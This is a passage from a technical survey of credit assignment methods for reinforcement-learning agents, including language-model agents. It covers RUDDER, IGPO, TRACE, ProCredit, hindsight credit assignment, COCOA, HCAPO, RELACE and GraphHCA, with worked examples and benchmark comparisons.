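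GAE's weights shrink in the same way. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPA-RL* that if the critic's predictions hardly change until the end, PPO's credit for an early action is the final prediction error multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ once for every step in between. An accurate critic would avoid this, but is hard to train when the only reward comes late.

### Crediting changes in the prediction

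Return decomposition obtains its predictor by ordinary supervised learning. The training examples are completed attempts cut off at each step, and the target is always the final result, so nothing has to travel back one state at a time. If $\hat g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the credit for that step is

$$c_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

In the two-tool task, an accurate predictor starts at 0.45 and moves to 0.8 after A or 0.1 after B, which gives these credits.

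| Attempt | Turn 1: tool | Turn 2: format | Turn 3: result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | +0.35 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.55 |
| A, failure | +0.35 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.45 |
| B, success | −0.35 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| B, failure | −0.35 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.45 |

In the lucky success with B, the tool choice gets −0.35 and the luck at turn 3 gets +0.90, whereas GRPO would have given both the same positive score. The improvement comes from using each change separately. Adding the changes from turn 1 onwards, as GAE does with $\lambda = 1$, gives the totals in the last column, which include the luck again.

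### RUDDER

RUDDER turns these changes into a new reward function. Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The best policies are therefore the same in both versions. Any division of the final reward that preserves each attempt's total produces a return-equivalent task, even one that gives the whole reward to an irrelevant step, but a good division makes learning faster.

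The best division, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues' definition, leaves an expected future reward of zero after every action. They prove that this happens when the expected reward for a step equals the change in action value,

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

In the table, the remaining credit after A is +0.20 with probability 0.8 and −0.80 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0. After B, it is +0.90 with probability 0.1 and −0.10 with probability 0.9, which also averages to 0. The action value already includes all the reward the agent can expect later, so later changes reflect only deviations from that expectation, which average to 0. The learner can therefore estimate an action's advantage by averaging its immediate reward, up to an offset that is the same for every action in the state. It doesn't need bootstrapping or the full return.

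The predictor in RUDDER is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. A network that evaluated each state separately would make a new error every time, and the difference between two errors would become a false reward. Consecutive LSTM predictions use the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel. Another problem arises when the last state reveals everything the agent did, because the network can then predict the return from that state and ignore the action that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this "explaining away" by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states. They then add any gap between the predicted and actual return as a final correction, so that the redistributed rewards sum exactly to the actual return.

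Return decomposition still needs a first success, because the predictor can only learn from attempts with different returns. A small reimplementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training the LSTM only once it has more than 256 episodes and at least two distinct returns.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of the alternatives to RUDDER. In one, an agent makes 20 moves but only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. In another, the agent has to approach a bomb, with a small penalty per step, for a large and uncertain reward at the end. The third has one real choice followed by a long series of random events. On all three tasks, RUDDER reached 90% of the best return in fewer episodes than every competitor, including eligibility traces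 with $\lambda = 0.9$, and its lead widened as the delay grew.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 games and ended with a higher average score on 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still score higher on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The gains were largest on four games that the team selected for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The LSTM takes extra time to train. It also has trouble with very long sequences, so on Atari it processed chunks of 500 frames.

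### Sending value to a remembered moment

Temporal Value Transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), assigns credit directly to an earlier step, skipping those in between. The agent stores its experiences in an external memory. When it later draws strongly on one of them, the method adds the value the agent now expects to the reward at the remembered moment. For example, if an agent recalled picking up a key as it reached a door, the method would add the value expected at the door to the reward for picking up the key.

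Value transport depends on the agent recalling the right memories. Pignatelli and colleagues describe retrieval as a sign that a memory correlates with the current return, which is weaker than showing that the earlier action caused that return. The method also adds the transported value to the task's reward, which changes the total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that it therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the best.

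### A progress score for each action

SPA-RL applies return decomposition to language-model agents. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model first imitates expert attempts and then makes ten attempts at each training task. A second model, the progress estimator, learns to give each action a score $\hat c_t$ such that the scores add up to the final reward $R$, by minimizing

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat c_t - R\Big)^2.$$

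PPO then trains the agent on these scores, plus 0.5 for every action that the environment can execute.

The loss constrains only the sum of the step scores. In the two-tool task, the estimator could give A a score of 0.8 at turn 1 and nothing later, or nothing at turn 1 and 0.8 at turn 3, where the transcript still shows which tool the agent picked. Both fit the final rewards equally well. RUDDER scores each step by the change in its predicted return, which leaves less freedom in where the credit goes because its network has to predict the return at every step. The bonus for executable actions also breaks return equivalence because it changes the episode's total reward. Twenty such actions add 10, compared with about 1 for success.

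Even so, the scores seem to carry useful information. When Wang, Leong and colleagues replaced them with random numbers or an even split of the final reward, the agent did about as well as with plain PPO, or worse. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, SPA-RL succeeded 79.1% of the time and PPO 73.9%. Much of that gain may come from the bonus, since training without the progress scores still reached 77.6%. The test set has 134 tasks, so the gap between 77.6% and 79.1% is two tasks. SPA-RL's advantage over PPO was largest on tasks that took 25 to 29 steps, where it completed 25% more. It did worse than PPO on tasks of under five steps.

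### Asking whether the answer became more predictable

The training data for agents that search for answers to questions usually contain the correct answers. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses them to score each turn without training a predictor. After each turn, IGPO appends the correct answer to the transcript and measures the probability that the current policy assigns to it. If $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer after turn $t$, the reward for the turn is $\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. IGPO standardizes these gains and the final rewards separately within each group of attempts, then credits each turn with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

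With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, IGPO raised the average F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) on seven question-answering benchmarks from 51.9 under GRPO to 60.2. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 32.3 to 48.9. The gain is larger for the weaker model partly because its groups more often contain identical results, which provide no training signal under GRPO. Scoring every turn in one pass added less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

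Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure the same kind of progress with a frozen copy of the starting model and a different scale. They define the remaining gap as $d_k = -\ell_k + 0.1$ and credit a tool call with

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap always earns a credit of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose one tool call raises $\ell$ from −5.1 to −5.0, and another nearly settles the answer by raising it from −0.2 to −0.1. IGPO's raw gain is 0.1 for both, but TRACE gives 0.02 to the first and 0.41 to the second. TRACE's total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so adding useless calls to an attempt doesn't increase it. IGPO loses this property when it subtracts the group's average gain from every turn.

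A search often returns only links, and the answer becomes more predictable once the agent opens one. TRACE therefore credits each call with an average of its own change and the next two, weighted in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. If a search changes nothing and the next call halves the gap, the search gets 0.23. But if the agent makes a useless call in between, that call gets 0.23 and the search gets 0.18. A call therefore gets more credit the closer it comes before a discovery, whether or not it led to it.

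TRACE adds this credit, at a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary GRPO score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard searches over a fixed set of documents, TRACE reached 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 30.0% for GRPO and 7.2% before training. With a 30-billion-parameter model it reached 42.6%, against 36.4% for GRPO and 39.7% for GSPO, the strongest baseline. In an ablation with the smaller model, raw changes in log-probability gave 32.4% and the log-ratio gave 35.5%. The longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried lowered the result to 28.9%, below GRPO. Each ablation result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

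Other methods vary the same signal. *A²TGPO* (2026) compares a turn's gain only with gains at the same turn number for the same question. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. use the answer's likelihood under a teacher model as a potential, which is a score attached to a state. They report an 11.8% improvement in exact-match accuracy over PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Credit for things that merely accompany success

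A predictor also responds to signs of success that the agent didn't cause, such as a test log that shows every test passed. If an accurate predictor gives the agent a 60% chance of having fixed the bug, opening the log raises the prediction by 0.4 when the tests passed and lowers it by 0.6 when they failed. The average change is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, so opening the log gets no credit on average, which is correct if the agent never acts on what it reads. The credit in any single run can still be noisy.

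Credit based on the log-probability of the correct answer behaves differently. If the "answer" is whether the tests passed, opening the log raises its log-probability by 0.51 in one case and 0.92 in the other, an average gain of 0.67. Information about the answer always earns credit on average, even if the agent never uses it. This is mostly harmless for a search agent, whose task is to find the answer, but it could reward an agent that has to change something for reading that doesn't help it make the change.

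Credit based on predicted success is also wrong when the predictor ignores information the agent used to choose its action. Suppose the agent in the two-tool task picks format 1 in 90% of attempts with tool A and 10% of attempts with tool B, and the predictor has learned to use the format but not the tool. Choosing format 1 then raises the predicted chance of success from 0.45 to 0.73 and receives +0.28 credit, although the format has no effect on success. Language-model predictors usually receive the whole transcript, but with limited training data they may still rely on such a shortcut.

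RUDDER argues that even a poor division leaves the best policy unchanged. In this example, the later credits do correct the error. After A, format 1 earns +0.28 and then +0.07 on average, while format 2 earns −0.28 and then +0.63, so both total +0.35. But the learner must count the later credits too, which brings back the noise that return decomposition was meant to remove. A learner that uses only the immediate credit would keep choosing format 1, although it is no better than format 2.

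It is hard to test directly whether a predictor has this fault. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks scored only on their outcome, so it checks whether progress estimates differ between successful and failed attempts. The baseline's estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points. A larger gap would show better prediction, but format 1 would also pass that test.

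Wang, Dai and colleagues instead tested the trained agents by taking questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered correctly, removing the final answers, and asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter agents, it succeeded on 92.0% of IGPO's transcripts and 89.0% of GRPO's. This is some evidence that IGPO's agents base their answers on the information they collect, but it is little help in judging the credit given to any single turn. The credit was more clearly wrong for the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", which has several valid answers. An agent that found one of them, Nathalie Sarraute, received −0.81 for the turn because the dataset listed someone else.

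### Predictions that go out of date

The right credit changes during training because it depends on the later policy. If the agent learns to pick A 90% of the time, the starting value rises to 0.73 and A's advantage falls to +0.07. A predictor trained earlier would still give A +0.35 and B −0.35. This does little harm, because both credits are too high by the same 0.28 and still differ by 0.70. It does more harm if the agent learns to swap B for A at turn 2, because the old predictor would still penalize picking B.

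RUDDER keeps retraining its LSTM as new episodes come in. IGPO measures each turn with the current policy, so its scores change along with the agent. SPA-RL trains its estimator on the agent's attempts from before reinforcement learning, so its estimates are the most likely to become outdated as the agent changes. TRACE freezes its model so that the scoring stays fixed while the agent trains. What it measures also depends less on the agent's later behaviour, because a document that contains the answer makes that answer more predictable to any model that reads it. When Tao and colleagues replaced the starting model with a checkpoint from training step 200, accuracy was 36.1% instead of 35.6%. This suggests that using an outdated model matters little here, but the test covers one kind of task in single runs.

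### Measuring progress

In some environments, progress can be measured instead of predicted. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks whose success depends on a list of automatic checks, and runs those checks after every turn. Progress $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$, and the reward for that turn is $0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$. Unlike a prediction, a measured change can't go out of date. A query that changes nothing in the environment receives no reward of its own.

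Suppose a user asks an agent to move one alarm and switch off two others. The agent reads the list, moves the alarm, switches off only one of the others and declares the task finished. The attempt fails, but two of three checks pass. ProCredit starts each turn's credit from the reward still to come, which is 0.33 for reading the list, 0.33 for moving the alarm, 0.17 for switching one off and 0 for declaring the task finished. It then subtracts the average over all turns in the group and adds a score for the whole attempt. Reading the list gets credit for the later progress, but a pointless query in its place would also get that credit.

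Ma and colleagues tested how finely to assign this signal on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated phone and web applications. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of tasks completed over three training runs of Qwen3.5 models.

| What gets separate credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt, final result only (GRPO) | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
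| Whole attempt, final progress added | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 1.4 |
| Turn | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| Token | 63.2 ± 3.7 | 74.6 ± 4.8 | 78.5 ± 3.6 |

Turn-level credit beat whole-attempt credit at every size, even when both used the same progress scores, so knowing when an attempt made progress was evidently more useful than knowing how far it got. Token-level credit did poorly at 4B and 9B and matched turn-level credit at 35B. The token-level method tested here spreads each turn's reward evenly along its tokens and adds no information about which tokens mattered, so its poor results don't rule out better token-level methods.

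Discounting had a larger effect than the choice of unit. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the scores of agents trained with turn-level credit to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% at the three sizes. With discounting, early turns receive less credit in a long successful run than in a short one, so agents learned to stop sooner. The additional failures were mostly on medium and hard tasks.

Intermediate checks also help when every attempt fails. In 54.9% of groups where every attempt failed with the 4B model, and 38.6% with the 9B model, the attempts differed in progress, so the agent could still learn from them. ProCredit requires an environment whose state the checks can inspect midway, and it counts all checks equally, even if some matter more for finishing the task. If all the checks pass only on the last turn, every turn gets the same credit, and ProCredit compares only whole attempts.

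## Hindsight credit assignment

Return decomposition credits a step by how much it changed the forecast of the result. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead ask how likely it is, given the result, that the agent took a particular action. In the two-tool task, the agent picks tool A in half of all attempts but in 89% of the successful ones, which shows that A helps. Each format is as common among successful attempts as among all attempts, so the choice of format deserves no credit.

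### Deriving credit with Bayes' rule

The hindsight distribution $h(a \mid s, z)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return from there on was $z$. Bayes' rule relates it to the policy:

$$h(a \mid s,z) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z \mid s,a)}{P(z \mid s)}.$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the hindsight ratio $h/\pi$, which is above 1 if the action made the return more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely, and 1 if it made no difference. In the two-tool task, $h(A \mid \text{success}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.889$, so the ratio is 1.78 for A and 0.22 for B.

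To get from this ratio to an advantage, take only the attempts that begin with $a$ and multiply each return by the inverse ratio, $\pi/h = P(z \mid s)/P(z \mid s,a)$. The average is then

$$\sum_z P(z \mid s,a)\; z\; \frac{P(z \mid s)}{P(z \mid s,a)} = \sum_z z\,P(z \mid s) = V(s).$$

The unweighted average over the same attempts is $Q(s,a)$, so the difference between the two is the advantage:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,Z)}\right) Z\right].$$

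In the two-tool task, failures contribute nothing because their return is 0. A success with A has weight $1 - 0.5/0.889 = 0.4375$, and A succeeds 80% of the time, so its average credit is $+0.35$. A success with B has weight $1 - 0.5/0.111 = -3.5$, and B succeeds 10% of the time, so its average credit is $-0.35$. These averages equal the true advantages, and computing them required no critic.

A lucky success with B now pushes the policy away from B, whereas the raw return would push it towards B. But the correction is rare and large, since nine in ten attempts with B get 0 and the tenth gets −3.5. The standard deviation of the change in A's score, as in the earlier table of updates, is 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the raw return and 0.18 for the return minus the starting value. Even with a perfect $h$, the formula is noisier in this task than using no correction.

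Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a second form, which conditions on later states instead of the return. For a task with a single reward $R$ in the final state $s_T$, it is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{h(a \mid s,s_T)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R\right].$$

This average includes all attempts from $s$, whichever action they began with, so one attempt can update the estimates for every action. If the final state shows only success or failure, each success counts as 1.78 for A and 0.22 for B, even when the agent used B. Since 45% of attempts succeed, the averages are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, which are the correct values. The standard deviation of the update falls to 0.19.

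Experiments on three small tasks, with 100 runs each, show these differences. In a chain of states that each offered a shortcut to the goal, the state form learned the shortcut faster than a standard actor-critic baseline. Its advantage grew when the policy rarely tried the shortcut, because attempts along the long path still provided information about the shortcut. In a task where only the first choice mattered and noisy rewards followed, the state form was least affected by the noise. The return form did no better than the baseline, since the return it conditions on includes that noise. In the third task, a one-step choice with noisy rewards, both forms beat the baseline, but only the return form did so when the agent couldn't see which state it had reached.

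### When the estimate fails

In practice $h$ is unknown and has to be learned. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) describes this as ordinary supervised classification, in which a network predicts the action from the state and the outcome, but leaves open how to do it with limited data. The true $h$ also depends on the policy, so it changes with every update and old attempts soon become unusable for training (Ramesh, He and colleagues, *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, 2026). A common remedy is to give the network the policy's own probabilities, so that it only has to learn a correction. Early in training there may be little to learn from, because the actions of an initial policy can carry little information about the return (*Hindsight-DICE*, 2023).

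An error in the estimate of $h$ changes the weight more when the action is rare. If the policy picks B only 1% of the time, the exact $h(B \mid \text{success})$ is 0.00126 and a lucky success with B has weight −6.9. A network that outputs 0.0005 instead is off by less than 0.001, but the resulting weight is −19.

The return form also fails when the agent's action can be inferred from the return. Its derivation assumes that every action can lead to every return that the policy can produce. Suppose a small time penalty makes the return for a success 1.00 with A and 0.99 with B. The return then shows which tool the agent used, so $h$ is 1 for that tool, and every success gets half its return as credit. On average A gets +0.40 and B gets +0.05, although B's true advantage is still −0.35. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) reports that the return form is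 biased in many relevant environments, even with an exact $h$.

The state form stays unbiased in this situation but loses its benefit. If the final state includes a transcript that records which tool was used, the ratio is 2 for A and 0 for B after a success with A, and 0 for A and 2 for B after a success with B. A's score then changes by +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, exactly as it would with the raw return. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state form is identical to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient that uses raw returns. A language-model agent whose state includes its full history always meets this condition.

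### Conditioning on the reward alone

Meulemans and colleagues' reply is COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), which conditions on a description $u$ of the rewarding outcome that leaves out how the agent got there. The contribution of an action is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

When $u$ is "success", this is +0.78 for A and −0.78 for B, regardless of what is in the transcript. The estimate is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with one rewarded step and one decision to train, the variance is lowest when $u$ is the reward itself.

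Their main test is a version of the key-and-door task with 100 steps between the key and the door, during which the agent collects apples of varying value. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved it almost immediately, as fast as a method that knew the true action values. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' forms did barely better than REINFORCE. The state records whether the agent holds the key, so the state form credits the decision about the key for every apple. COCOA also beat the alternatives when networks had to learn the coefficients. COCOA did worse when an apple was worth as much as the treasure, because the reward no longer distinguished them. A variant that conditions on learned features of the rewarding object avoided this problem.

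COCOA treats the reward on the current step as REINFORCE does. Ramesh and colleagues built a task with noisy rewards in which this slowed learning even with a perfect $h$. Their correction for this matters less when the only reward comes at the end. They also found that ordinary actor-critic methods remain preferable when informative feedback soon follows an action. *Look Back* (2026) found that COCOA's results on its own test environments varied considerably more between random seeds than those of a competing simulator-based method.

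Meulemans and colleagues show that the coefficient measures the causal effect of the action, provided the state includes everything that influenced the agent's choice. This effect is averaged over newly sampled randomness. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, pursue a stricter comparison, which changes the action and keeps everything else the same, including the randomness.

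For an agent that gets a single pass or fail, conditioning on success simplifies the ratio to

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Hindsight is therefore another way to estimate the usual action values. It helps only if the left-hand side is easier to estimate than the right.

### Asking the model about its own actions

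A language model can estimate $h$ without a separate network, because its prompt can include the outcome. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build their method, HCAPO, on this idea. After a group of attempts ends, HCAPO adds the final state to the prompt for each turn and measures how probable the agent's model finds the action it took. For an action of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is

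$$p^{H}_t = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, s_T)\Big).$$

HCAPO divides the score by its average over the attempt and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives a weight $\rho_t$. The step's estimated value is $\rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R$, with $\gamma = 0.95$. HCAPO standardizes these values within the group, sets negative ones in successful attempts to 0, and adds the rest to the GRPO score. The scoring generates no new text and takes 8.3% of the training time.

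The average in the denominator is a poor substitute for $\pi(a \mid s)$. Tan and colleagues justify it by noting that the policy's probability equals the hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over different actions in one attempt, which all share the same outcome. Suppose the agent in the two-tool task picks format 1 by habit, 95% of the time. Conditioning on success leaves that probability at 0.95 and raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.889, so the true ratios are 1.00 for the format and 1.78 for the tool. If each action is a single token, HCAPO's weights are 1.007 for the format and 0.993 for the tool, which gives the habitual format more credit than the tool choice that affected the outcome.

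*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing denominator. It scores the same action with the final observation in the prompt ($p^{H}_t$) and without it ($p_t$), then takes the ratio $u_t = p^{H}_t / p_t$. It divides this ratio by the attempt's average ratio and clips the result to get a weight. Without the flattening exponent or the clipping, the example now gives weights of 0.72 for the format and 1.28 for the tool. RELACE multiplies the discounted return by this weight and, like GiGPO, compares the weighted returns of visits to the same state. It keeps HCAPO's rule against negative corrections in successful attempts and adds the GRPO score.

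HCAPO and RELACE also depart from the theory by weighting each return only by the ratio for the action taken, whereas Harutyunyan and colleagues' state form averages over attempts with any first action. With exact ratios, the average for an action is then $Q^2/V$ instead of $Q$, or 1.42 for A and 0.02 for B. This preserves the ranking of actions within a state but exaggerates the differences between them. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that the original guarantee of unbiasedness does not carry over.

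Failed attempts have a reward of 0, so their weighted returns are 0 regardless of the model's scores. Neither method can therefore use those scores to find the mistake in a failed attempt, though RELACE can still compare the attempt's steps with successful visits to the same states.

### One success probability per state

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model at all. They assume that each action leads to exactly one next state $s'$, and that the chance of eventual success depends only on the current state. If $\Phi(s)$ is that chance, the hindsight ratio is

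$$\frac{h(a \mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}.$$

The problem shrinks from estimating a distribution over all possible texts to estimating one number per state. GraphHCA merges identical states across a group of eight attempts into a graph and gives each action its observed frequency $\hat q$. It sets $\hat\Phi$ to 1 at the goal and 0 at failures, and elsewhere solves

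$$\hat\Phi(s) = 0.95 \sum_a \hat q(a \mid s)\, \hat\Phi(s').$$

The factor 0.95 penalizes long detours and guarantees a unique solution even when the graph contains loops. The credit for a step is $\log\hat\Phi(s') - \log\hat\Phi(s)$, with a floor of 0.01 on $\hat\Phi$ to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA standardizes this credit among all steps that leave the same state and adds it to the GRPO score. Those steps share the same $\hat\Phi(s)$, so standardization cancels it. Although the method is derived from hindsight, it therefore compares steps only by how promising their next states are.

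Pooling the continuations that follow the same choice helps when a good choice is followed by bad luck. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, tool A succeeds once and fails once, while tool B fails twice. In the failed attempt with A, GRPO gives the tool choice an advantage of −0.58 and GiGPO gives it −1.15. GraphHCA gives it +0.42 because it combines the two continuations after A.

GraphHCA can also worsen the problem of small samples. In the lopsided ALFWorld group described earlier, the rare action succeeded on its only try. If no other attempt passed through the state after it, that state's estimated chance of success is 100%. Ignoring discounting, GraphHCA then gives the action a step credit of +2.65, compared with +0.38 under GiGPO.

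The assumptions are plausible for simulated households and puzzles but less so for a live website, where the same click may lead to different pages. Even in a simulator, merging states ignores how many steps remain and, as in GiGPO, what the agent remembers. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe $\hat\Phi$ as a surrogate for the true probability.

### Results on shared benchmarks

All three papers train Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

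| Method and origin of the figures | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as reported with HCAPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, as reported with HCAPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 87.2 | 96.9 | – | – |
| GRPO, as reported with GraphHCA | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, as reported with GraphHCA | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
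| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO, as reported with RELACE | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, as reported with RELACE | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

Every method clearly beats GRPO, but the margins over GiGPO are harder to interpret. GRPO's result for the 7B model on ALFWorld ranges from 73.4% to 83.3% across the papers, a wider spread than any gap between a hindsight method and GiGPO. HCAPO beats GiGPO by 0.3 to 3.5 points, but on WebShop at 7B HCAPO scores below GiGPO's better variant, which reached 75.2%. The GraphHCA and RELACE papers quote HCAPO's results without smoothing, but with smoothing HCAPO equals GraphHCA on ALFWorld at 7B.

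Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on seven question sets that require searching. They report averages of 44.3% for a 3B model and 48.3% for a 7B model, against 42.1% and 47.2% for GiGPO. However, the seven individual scores they list average 43.5% and 47.3%, which reduces the gain at 7B to 0.1 points. GraphHCA was also tested on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a 3B model that reads images solved 84.0% after training with GraphHCA, compared with 71.1% for GRPO and 79.0% for GiGPO.

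GraphHCA has the most informative ablations. Replacing only the average over actions with the best observed continuation lowered the 1.5B model's ALFWorld success rate from 95.7% to 90.1%. GraphGPO, which scores steps by the shortest path to the goal, reached a similar 91.0%, so how often a route works seems to matter as well as how short it is. GraphHCA's step credit alone reached 92.5%. Stronger discounting lowered success, to 90.7% at a factor of 0.55, while changing the floor shifted it by at most 1.6 points. The graph calculations took 0.062% of the running time.

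HCAPO's ablation varies the weight of its whole step-level term, which also includes the discount. With the 1.5B model, ALFWorld success rose from 72.8% at weight 0 to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at weights 0.2, 0.5 and 1. In a 20-step success, discounting alone makes the last step worth 2.7 times the first, while the clipped hindsight weights can differ by a factor of at most 1.5. The paper doesn't include a control with every $\rho_t$ set to 1, which would show how much the model's judgement adds.

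RELACE's comparison on WebShop with the 1.5B model comes closer to isolating the judgement. GiGPO's unweighted returns gave 73.8%, weighting them by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and weighting them by the hindsight score divided by the original score gave 79.4%. This ordering supports restoring the denominator, though RELACE's result had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, and GiGPO also lacks RELACE's smoothing and masking. Weighting only the action under evaluation, and not the returns it was compared with, gave only 60.9%.

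### Contribution or rationalization

A model that knows an attempt succeeded may judge the actions in it sensible just because of that success. Even a model that reasons perfectly could give misleading scores, because HCAPO and RELACE show it the final state or observation, which may contain traces of the actions. Suppose the final output in the two-tool task shows which format the agent used but not which tool. Each format has a prior probability of 0.5, so the exact hindsight ratio is 2 for the format the agent used and 1.78 for tool A. The format gets the higher ratio, even though it is irrelevant to success, because it is visible in the output. COCOA's remedy would be to tell the model only that the attempt succeeded.

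The models' scores also seem to miss real contributions. Tan and colleagues observed that the model readily identifies the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gives low scores to necessary steps such as going to the right place or opening a container. Their smoothing is meant to compensate for this by averaging each step's value with the next one's. It added 5.5 points on ALFWorld with the 7B model but only 0.2 with the 1.5B model.

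In RELACE's records of the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the actions had an average score of 0.92 under the original prompt and 0.28 once the prompt included the outcome. If the model's probabilities were exact, adding the outcome would raise the average log-probability of the actions taken or leave it unchanged, so a fall this large suggests that the model was reacting to an unfamiliar prompt. Dividing by the attempt's average removes the part of the fall common to all steps in the attempt, but not the part that differs between them. The gap narrowed during training, and the hindsight score rose to 0.69 over the last 50 training steps.

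As evidence for HCAPO, Tan and colleagues report that redundant actions became rarer during training and that WebShop attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. However, they identify redundant actions using the same hindsight score that the training rewards, and the discount alone would shorten attempts. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the base model's reasoning and that adding the outcome takes the model outside its usual data. Chakrabarti and Indurthi make a weaker claim for their weights, which they call "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution", and leave the relation to an action's usefulness for future work. GraphHCA avoids the problem by counting outcomes, but its counts still depend on whether the merged states are alike.

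Checking the hindsight scores against reruns, as Chen and colleagues did for messages between models, could settle much of this. ALFWorld and WebShop would allow it because they are simulators, but none of the three papers reports such a test.

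## Relabelled goals and feedback given after the fact

Hindsight ratios use the result of an attempt to reweight its actions. Other methods change the goal after an attempt, give the answer to a critic that scores each step, or give feedback to a copy of the model and train the agent to match that copy's token probabilities. All of these methods use information that the agent didn't have when it acted. The possible failures depend on whether that information changes the task, the score or the behaviour that the agent imitates.

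### Changing the goal

An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its attempt shows how to get there. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this into an algorithm, usually called HER. The policy and the action value take the goal $g$ as an extra input, so one network learns many tasks. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts goal $g$ and receives −1 for every step at which the goal is not met.
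2. Each step goes into a memory together with $g$ and its reward.
3. The same step goes into the memory again with a goal $g'$ that the attempt did reach, and with the reward recomputed for $g'$.
4. The learner updates its estimate of $Q(s,a,g)$ from a random sample of both kinds of step.

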